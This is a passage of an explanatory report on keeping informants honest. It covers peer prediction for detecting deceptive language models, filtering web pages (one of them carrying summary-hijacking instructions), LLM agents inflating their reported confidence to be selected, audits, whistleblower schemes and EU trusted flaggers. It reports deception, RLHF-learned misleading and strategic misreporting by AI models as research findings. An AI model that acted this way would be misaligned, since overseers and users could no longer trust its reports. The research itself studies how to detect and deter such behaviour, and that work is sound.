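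In the training experiment, the researchers first damaged Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then repaired it with 120,000 pairs of answers, one in each pair with a high peer-prediction score and the other with a low score. Four copies of Llama supplied the answers, one of which was told to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. The questions came from a set of 37,079 across 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

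The repaired model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It did better than a model trained on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge that graded each answer directly. But three of the four copies supplying answers were honest, so the experiment did not test whether the method can repair a model when most of its peers are deceptive.

A weak expert often detected deception better than a strong one. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the answer itself and so learns little from the other models, while a weak expert depends on them, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score. They found a similar pattern with a model that had learned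 to mislead people from ordinary RLHF rather than from instructions to deceive.

Results varied across individual pairings. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, an expert with 360 million parameters gave the honest copy the higher score 79% of the time. An expert with 3 billion parameters did so 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. A developer would have to test each expert on questions with known answers before relying on it.

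The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Developers therefore have little reason to expect the method to help with tact or good judgement.

### Deceptive majorities and shared mistakes

The theorems cover the case where one model deceives and the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four copies of Llama containing one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored higher. In those latter groups, half or most of the answers the expert was predicting were deceptive, and another deceptive answer helped it more than an honest one did.

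An expert with 360 million parameters was harder to mislead. It favoured honest answers when two of the four models were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three were. In every group, a model would have scored better on average by being honest if the others had not changed their behaviour. These results are encouraging, but deceivers who had agreed on one detailed false answer would be a harder test, because each one's answer would make the others' very easy to predict.

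Shared mistakes are harder to address, because the proofs only concern honesty, and a model counts as honest if it reports the answer it privately arrived at, even if that answer is wrong. If several models have learned the same popular myth from the same websites, they can all repeat it honestly and predict each other's answers well. Using models from different companies might help, but only where their training data differ on the point in question.

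### Scoring web pages against each other

Jiang and colleagues use peer prediction in Truthful Text Summarization, their method for removing unreliable web pages before an AI assistant writes its answer.

To score a page, the system writes a draft summary from the other pages and splits it into claims, such as "The Louvre is open on Tuesdays". Because the draft excludes the page being scored, that page's author can't choose the claims used to judge it. A language model then records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim. The system scores the page by comparing it with every other page. It removes pages that score below a threshold and writes a new summary from the rest.

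The scoring rule fixes one weakness of rewarding agreement, which is that two pages can always agree by supporting every claim. It takes the rate at which two pages agree on the same claim and subtracts the rate at which one page's position on a claim matches the other's position on a different claim. Suppose half the claims are true and two honest pages each judge 80% of them correctly, independently of each other. They agree on the same claim 68% of the time and match on different claims 50% of the time, so they score 0.18. Two pages that support every claim match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score 0.

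Jiang and colleagues prove that honest, careful writing becomes the best strategy as the number of claims grows, but their general bound on random error is loose. It guarantees that a page's score falls within 0.1 of its expected value 95% of the time only with about 1,660 claims, far more than a short answer contains. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound allows, and in the experiments the scores clearly separated good pages from bad ones.

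The main experiments used 1,100 questions from Natural Questions (a collection of Google searches) and 1,299 from ClashEval (which covers topics such as news and drugs). A language model wrote seven documents for each question. Four were reliable, one was correct but very brief, one contained a plausible falsehood, and one contained instructions meant to hijack the summary. The table shows how often the final summary gave the correct answer.

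| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Model told to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Separate check for majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Unreliable sources removed | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The improvement is large and costs about $0.07 per question. But the four reliable documents closely paraphrased the same reference answer, so they agreed far more than independent websites would.

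### Pages that agree on a lie

Jiang and colleagues also tested a group of four pages that contradicted every claim. Simple majority scoring rewarded the group and ranked the page with the hidden instructions above the truthful ones. Jiang and colleagues' method gave the four pages scores near zero and still ranked the truthful pages highest.

This group was easy to defeat because its pages gave the same response to everything. But if a company published several versions of one false story, its pages would all support the same claims and contradict the same others. If they supported half the claims, any two pages would match 100% of the time on the same claim and about 50% of the time on different claims. Each pair would score 0.50, nearly three times the score of two honest pages that are each right 80% of the time.

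A dishonest minority could outscore an honest majority this way. Suppose three of seven pages follow the same false story, which bears no relation to the truth, and the other four are honest and 80% accurate. Averaged over its comparisons with the other six pages, each false page scores 0.17 and each honest page 0.09. If the honest pages were always right, they would score 0.25 and beat the false ones. The method therefore protects users best on questions that careful authors rarely get wrong, because honest sources then seldom disagree.

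The proof excludes such a group by assuming that pages err independently. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-copies break this assumption and recommend removing them first. That would catch a press release that ten websites reprinted with small changes. It might not catch ten articles in which a language model repeated the same false claims in different styles, and it could not correct errors that honest authors had all taken from the same outdated guidebook.

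The system works least well for a truthful page that all the others contradict. It penalises a page for contradicting the others, though not for adding something they don't mention. When one page contradicts ten that agree, Jiang and colleagues accept that comparing the pages gives no reason to prefer the exception. They suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation, so that an official weather warning could outweigh ten advertisements. The system then needs outside evidence of which sources deserve that reputation, such as a record of past claims that somebody has checked.

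## Do audits, penalties and protected identities keep reports honest?

Audits and penalties keep reports honest when the overseer can discover the truth often enough and the penalty is large compared with the informant's stake. But they also frighten off honest people. Hiding informants' identities encourages frightened people to speak, but it makes liars harder to punish, because penalties work only if the overseer knows who sent the report.

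### How many reports must an overseer audit?

An audit is a costly check of a report against the facts, which an overseer makes on some reports only. Suppose an undetected lie gains the informant 50 and a detected one costs 200. If the overseer audits a random share a of all reports, and every audit finds the truth, a lie is worth on average:

50 × (1 − a) − 200 × a

At an audit rate of 10%, an informant still gains 25 on average by lying. At 20% the average gain is zero, so auditing more than 20% of reports removes the reason to lie. In general, the audit rate must exceed g/(g + L), where g is the gain from an undetected lie and L is the loss from a detected one.

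To use this formula, the overseer needs to know the informant's stake. A farmer who would gain 800 from a neighbour's arrest has a reason to lie unless the soldiers audit at least 80% of reports. The required rate also rises if audits miss some lies. If they detect only half, the overseer must audit 40% of reports to deter the informant who would gain 50, and if they detect fewer than one in five, even auditing every report would not deter him. The audits must also be unpredictable, since an informant who knows that patrols never check reports from remote hamlets can safely lie about them.

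An overseer can audit fewer reports if it raises the penalty for false ones. With a penalty of 4,950, auditing 1% of reports is enough to deter false reporting. Armed groups that whipped or shot false accusers relied on severe penalties because they seldom had the means to investigate.

### What mistakes cost honest informants

Audits also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly condemn 10% of the honest reports they examine. With an audit rate of 20% and a penalty of 200, the average penalty for sending an honest report is 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 = 4. People whose stake in the outcome is worth less than 4 to them stay silent.

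Those people are often the ones an overseer most wants to hear from. A passer-by with no stake in the matter may not think that reporting what they saw is worth a loss of 4, while a liar who stands to gain 100 still comes out 40 ahead on average. The same audits can therefore deter disinterested witnesses without deterring the liars who have the most to gain.

Even perfect audits have this effect if the overseer can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. A witness who is 90% sure of what they saw has a 10% chance of being wrong, so they face the same average loss of 4.

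For each penalty, the table shows the lowest audit rate that removes the gain of 50, and an honest reporter's expected loss at that rate if 10% of audits of honest reports wrongly judge them dishonest.

| Penalty | Audit rate | Average cost of an honest report | Honest informants punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 2.5 | 1 in 20 |
| 200 | 20% | 4 | 1 in 50 |
| 4,950 | 1% | 4.95 | 1 in 1,000 |

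Honest informants lose least on average when penalties are mild and audits are frequent, but this approach takes the most staff and time. The overseer can save both by auditing rarely and penalizing harshly, but a small chance of ruin may frighten people more than their average loss would explain.

The overseer could also compensate honest informants. Paying about 22 for every report that an audit confirmed would offset the average loss of 4. A liar would gain nothing from these payments as long as audits never confirmed a false report.

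### Should the overseer know who the informant is?

An overseer can punish a false accuser only if it knows who the accuser is, but people who fear retaliation want to stay anonymous. In Kalyvas's model, residents inform only when the risk of revenge is low enough, so a system that records names loses reports from the places where informants are in most danger.

The usual compromise is confidentiality, where the overseer knows the informant's name but the accused does not. However, staff may leak the name, and in a small group the overseer can expose the informant just by acting on the report. If only one bookkeeper knows about a fraud, her employer will know who reported it when inspectors arrive.

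### Acting without a report

An overseer can protect the bookkeeper by sometimes investigating when nobody has complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013) model this idea in *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*. In their model, an overseer relies on an employee who knows whether an official is corrupt. The official can't see what the employee reports but can see whether an investigation follows, and threatens in advance to punish the employee if one does.

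If the overseer investigates after every complaint and never otherwise, an investigation proves that the employee talked. A threat from the official then keeps the employee quiet, so no investigation takes place and the official never has to carry out the threat.

Now suppose the overseer investigates 35% of the officials whose employees complain and 12% of those whose employees don't. A corrupt official who has silenced an employee still faces a 12% chance of investigation. If investigated, the official must punish the employee to keep the threat credible, even though doing so also hurts the official. The official must also threaten a worse punishment than before, because staying silent no longer guarantees that the employee will avoid it.

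The next table applies this to the payoffs from an illustration in the paper. Corruption is worth 3 to the official. An investigation lowers a corrupt official's payoff by 10 and an honest one's by 4, and each unit of harm to the employee lowers the official's payoff by 5. The employee values an investigation of a corrupt official at 3 after complaining and at 1 otherwise.

| Official's choice | Overseer investigates every complaint and nobody else | Overseer investigates 35% after a complaint and 12% without one |
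|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | 0 | −0.48 |
| Be corrupt, make no threat | −7 | −0.50 |
| Be corrupt, threaten the employee | 3 | −0.63 |

Under the first policy, the official does best by being corrupt and threatening the employee. Under the second, the official does slightly better by being honest than by choosing either form of corruption.

If the second policy works perfectly, no official is corrupt, so the 12% of officials the overseer investigates are all innocent. The overseer also has to leave most complaints uninvestigated. If it acted on every complaint, officials could infer more from an investigation about what the employee had reported, and the overseer would need to investigate just over 13% of officials who had drawn no complaint. The version published in 2019, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, keeps the central finding that an overseer can silence its informants by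 responding too readily to what they report.

An overseer may be tempted to skip investigations it has no specific reason to make. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that lotteries could remove this temptation. Each employee chooses between a lottery for complaints, which has a 35% chance of producing the word "investigate", and another with a 12% chance. The overseer sees only the result and always obeys it. It can't tell which lottery any one employee chose, but it can estimate how many complained. If 14.3% of the results are "investigate", about 10% of the employees chose the lottery for complaints.

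### Learning from informants with grudges

Some employees would like the overseer to investigate an honest official, for example to get the official's job. Chassang and Padró i Miquel extend their model to include such employees and find that the overseer then cannot infer how common corruption is from the number of complaints under a single policy, because spiteful employees may raise that number and threats may lower it.

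The overseer can learn more by comparing two policies. Suppose it doubles both rates, from 12% and 35% to 24% and 70%. An investigation is exactly as revealing as before, so employees have no new reason to change what they say about the same conduct. The only officials who change their conduct are those who become honest because investigations are more common. If complaints fall from 30% of employees to 10%, at least 20% of the officials must have been corrupt under the old policy. The overseer can get this figure without checking any reports or knowing which employees hold grudges.

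This inference assumes that officials control employees through threats. If officials instead pay employees for silence, more frequent investigations can increase corruption, because officials pay only when no investigation happens. The inference also requires the overseer to try the policies on comparable groups of officials.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate the main idea with a change in British accounting oversight. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel examined a company's accounts only after a complaint, so a company under review could guess that its own auditor had complained. From 2005, the panel also reviewed companies without a complaint. Complaints rose from about 4 a year between 1999 and 2004 to about 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. The economists call this only a suggestive anecdote because European accounting standards were changing at the same time.

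Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023). A phone survey asked 2,245 garment workers at two plants in Bangladesh whether their supervisors had threatened or harassed them. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a worker could blame the system for any complaint against a supervisor. Compared with asking directly, this raised reports of physical harassment by 290% (from a rate of 1.5%), sexual harassment by 271% (from 1.8%) and threats by 45% (from 9.9%). Friendly conversation before the questions and leaving out team names had only weak effects.

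The experiment didn't verify the complaints, so some of the additional ones could be false. But a recorded complaint of this kind is a poor way to harm an innocent supervisor, because nobody can treat it as proof. Suppose the survey turns 20% of denials into complaints and 6% of workers really complain. About 25% of workers then have a complaint on record, but only about a quarter of them actually complained. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that this noise limits how severely an employer can respond. The noise also rules out penalties for lying, since a worker with a complaint on record may never have made one.

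The results also imply that a rule requiring two accusers would miss most cases, however honest workers were. On teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment, the estimated chance that there was a second was only 8%. It was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats.

### AI agents that exaggerate to be selected

An overseer that creates an informant's stake can try to cancel that stake instead of relying on penalties alone. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six AI agents and a coordinator. Each agent finds material in answer to a question and reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how confident it is that the material is relevant. The coordinator selects the two agents that report the highest confidence, so an agent that benefits from selection has a reason to exaggerate.

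The researchers tested language-model agents of different sizes on 200 questions. They fixed each agent's material, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its final confidence under different payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being selected, reported confidence was 0.218 higher than under a neutral request, and 95.8% of eligible agents exaggerated enough to cross the cutoff for selection. Adding a proper scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities, reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

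The scoring rule fails because a small exaggeration can be enough to get an agent selected. Suppose an agent thinks its material has a 60% chance of being relevant, needs to claim more than 65% to be selected, and gains 0.1 from selection. Claiming 66% lowers its expected score by the square of 0.06, or 0.0036, so its net gain is about 0.096. A larger penalty narrows the range in which exaggeration is worthwhile, but an agent close enough to the cutoff can always gain.

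One solution, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 2011, is to charge selected agents exactly what selection is worth to them. Their payoff then depends only on their score, which honesty maximises. Zhou and colleagues add two more payments. A selected agent earns more if an audit finds its material relevant, and it pays for the value of the rival it displaced, as in the VCG payments for raters. If the agent in the example exaggerates and displaces a rival with a confidence of 65%, it earns 0.60 on average from its own material but pays 0.65, so exaggerating costs it 0.05 and also lowers its score.

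The coordinator audits a random sample of agents, including some it didn't select, and scales up the payments to make up for the missing audits. At the default audit rate of 30%, the payment for each audited result is multiplied by three and a third, so the average incentive is the same as if the coordinator had audited everyone.

In a second test, the agents could use a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every possible report without recommending one. The scoring rule did badly by itself, with 75.3% of eligible agents crossing the cutoff. That share was 2.1% with Boutilier's charge and 0.8% with the full audited method. The right baseline for these two figures is 75.3%, because the earlier 51.6% came from the test without a calculator.

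The simpler method matched the selection that honest reports would have produced on 92.5% of the questions, compared with 85.5% for the full method. But the full method did better when the payoff estimates were unreliable. In simulations with moderate error in those estimates, 11.2% of reports wrongly changed the selection under the full method, compared with 18.6% under the simpler one.

Rare audits save money but make payments erratic. When the coordinator audited each agent with 10% probability, payments varied 15 to 30 times as much as with full audits, and more than half of the rounds had no audit. A person or a small company might object to this variation, though an agent that cares only about its average payoff would not.

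The guarantee requires the coordinator to know exactly how much each agent gains from being selected. When the coordinator misjudged this gain by 5%, the full method selected the same agents as it would have with honest reports in only 46.5% of cases, and the simpler method did so in about 15%. Neither method covers benefits from outside the system or agreements between agents. For example, a travel agent's AI system that earns a commission when the coordinator recommends its hotel would still have a reason to exaggerate unless the coordinator knew about the commission and charged for it.

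### Trusted flaggers and repeat abusers in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, instead gives priority to informants who can lose a valuable status. Under Article 22, national regulators can name an organisation a "trusted flagger", and platforms must handle its notices about illegal content first. Van de Kerkhof (2025) explains in *Article 22 Digital Services Act* that platforms had long offered such priority voluntarily. The act turned it into an official status that a regulator can take away.

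An applicant for trusted flagger status under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) must show that it has expertise, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately and objectively. Once approved, it must publish a report on its work every year, and a regulator can suspend or revoke its status if its notices are imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported. Platforms still have to verify every notice, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*.

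The law requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms, but it allows them to have a stake in what they report. The Bank of Ireland, one of more than 70 trusted flaggers by May 2026, presumably has an interest in removing scams that use its name. That interest may make it good at finding them. It has a reason to be careful because it could lose its status, and its reports get priority only within its official area of expertise.

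Trusted flaggers can also ease the dilemma over identity. Some act on reports from the public, so a frightened person can talk to an organisation that checks the evidence and sends the notice under its own name. The platform then has a known informant it can hold responsible, and the accused doesn't learn who first complained.

The main weakness is that platforms have received few notices through this channel. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube received 741,820 legal notices in the first half of 2025, 22 of them from trusted flaggers. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares how eight platforms responded to both kinds of notice in the second half of the year. The table shows figures from three of those platforms' own reports.

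| Platform | Actions after trusted flaggers' notices | Actions after other notices |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84 | 418,761 |
| Facebook | 1,116 | 155,213 |
| X | 922 | 388,095 |

These numbers are unreliable because they often don't match the public EU database, where platforms must also record each decision. YouTube reported 84 actions after trusted flaggers' notices, but the database contains 1. It contains none by X. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions after ordinary notices, while the database has about 1.76 million. Both sources still show that trusted flaggers account for a tiny share of the actions, but not whether their notices were more accurate than ordinary ones.

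Part of the explanation is that trusted flagger status takes a lot of work to get and brings no money. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Several had no budget for the work and fitted it around their other duties. Meta accepted only 20 web addresses per report, so flaggers had to split up longer lists, and another platform accepted 10 at a time through a link that expired after an hour. Seven organisations can't represent all trusted flaggers, but their accounts suggest that an overseer can't count on careful informants to work unpaid.

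On 29 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to award, suspend and revoke trusted flagger status (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). The Commission planned to adopt the final version in the second half of the year.

Under Article 23, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must warn people who often send "manifestly unfounded" notices and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable time. The word "manifestly" protects people who make honest mistakes, but also liars whose stories sound plausible. The penalty is mild for anyone who can open another account, and it has little effect on a mass-reporting campaign in which a thousand people each send one false complaint, because none of them does so often.

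### False copyright notices in the United States

US copyright law makes some false accusers pay damages. Platforms have a strong reason to comply with copyright notices, because quickly removing the material generally protects them from liability for it. Section 512(f) lets the victim of a false notice sue the sender for the resulting losses, including legal fees.

The sender of a copyright takedown notice is liable only for knowingly misrepresenting something in it. In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.*, a mother sued over the removal of a 29-second video of her small child dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that copyright owners must consider whether a use is lawful before they demand its removal, but that a sincere belief is enough, even if it is unreasonable. This protects honest senders from being punished for mistakes, but it also makes liars hard to catch,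 because the victim has to prove what the sender believed.

Some victims of false copyright notices have won in court. In 2004 a court found that Diebold, a maker of voting machines, had knowingly misused such notices to suppress internal emails about flaws in its products, and the company paid $125,000. But few people will go to court over a deleted home video. If a false notice gained its sender $50 and only one in 1,000 led to a penalty, the penalty would have to be about $50,000 to outweigh the gain, whereas the victim's actual losses may be close to zero.

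Errors remain common in automated removal requests. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample of these requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that clearly didn't match the work named in the request, and nearly 30% were questionable in some way. Most of these were probably careless rather than malicious, and a rule that punishes only deliberate lies gives companies little reason to check their software.

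### Rewards for whistleblowers

Rewards can persuade honest people to come forward when the risk of retaliation would otherwise keep them silent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, and they usually receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers.

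Both programmes pay only when a case succeeds, so a false report normally earns nothing. US forces in Afghanistan paid for names before anyone had proved the accusations, so false reports were profitable. Paying after a successful case works like paying for confirmed reports in the audit example, but the money may come years later and many honest informants never receive it.

The SEC also partly resolves the dilemma over identity. A whistleblower can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, who must verify their identity and keep a copy of the report that the whistleblower has signed under penalty of perjury. The SEC learns the name before it pays a reward. Someone who lies therefore takes a legal risk, while the employer need not learn who reported it.

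These safeguards don't stop worthless tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. The SEC can permanently bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for rewards. Under the False Claims Act, a court can order someone who brings a clearly frivolous case to pay the defendant's legal fees.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many false accusations rewards cause, because most tips never lead to a finding either way. In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), Nyreröd and Spagnolo reviewed the evidence, mostly from the United States, and found little support for the fear that rewards produce large numbers of malicious claims. That evidence comes from programmes that demand proof and pay only after a successful case, so it is weak evidence about the effects of paying for every accusation.

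Protection from dismissal can also attract false claims. In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) let employees protect themselves from being fired by reporting their employer for fraud. When protection was easy to get, employees made more true reports but also more false ones, because unproductive employees filed false reports to keep their jobs. Participants playing prosecutors then became less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent against fraud. Stricter conditions for protection reduced these effects.
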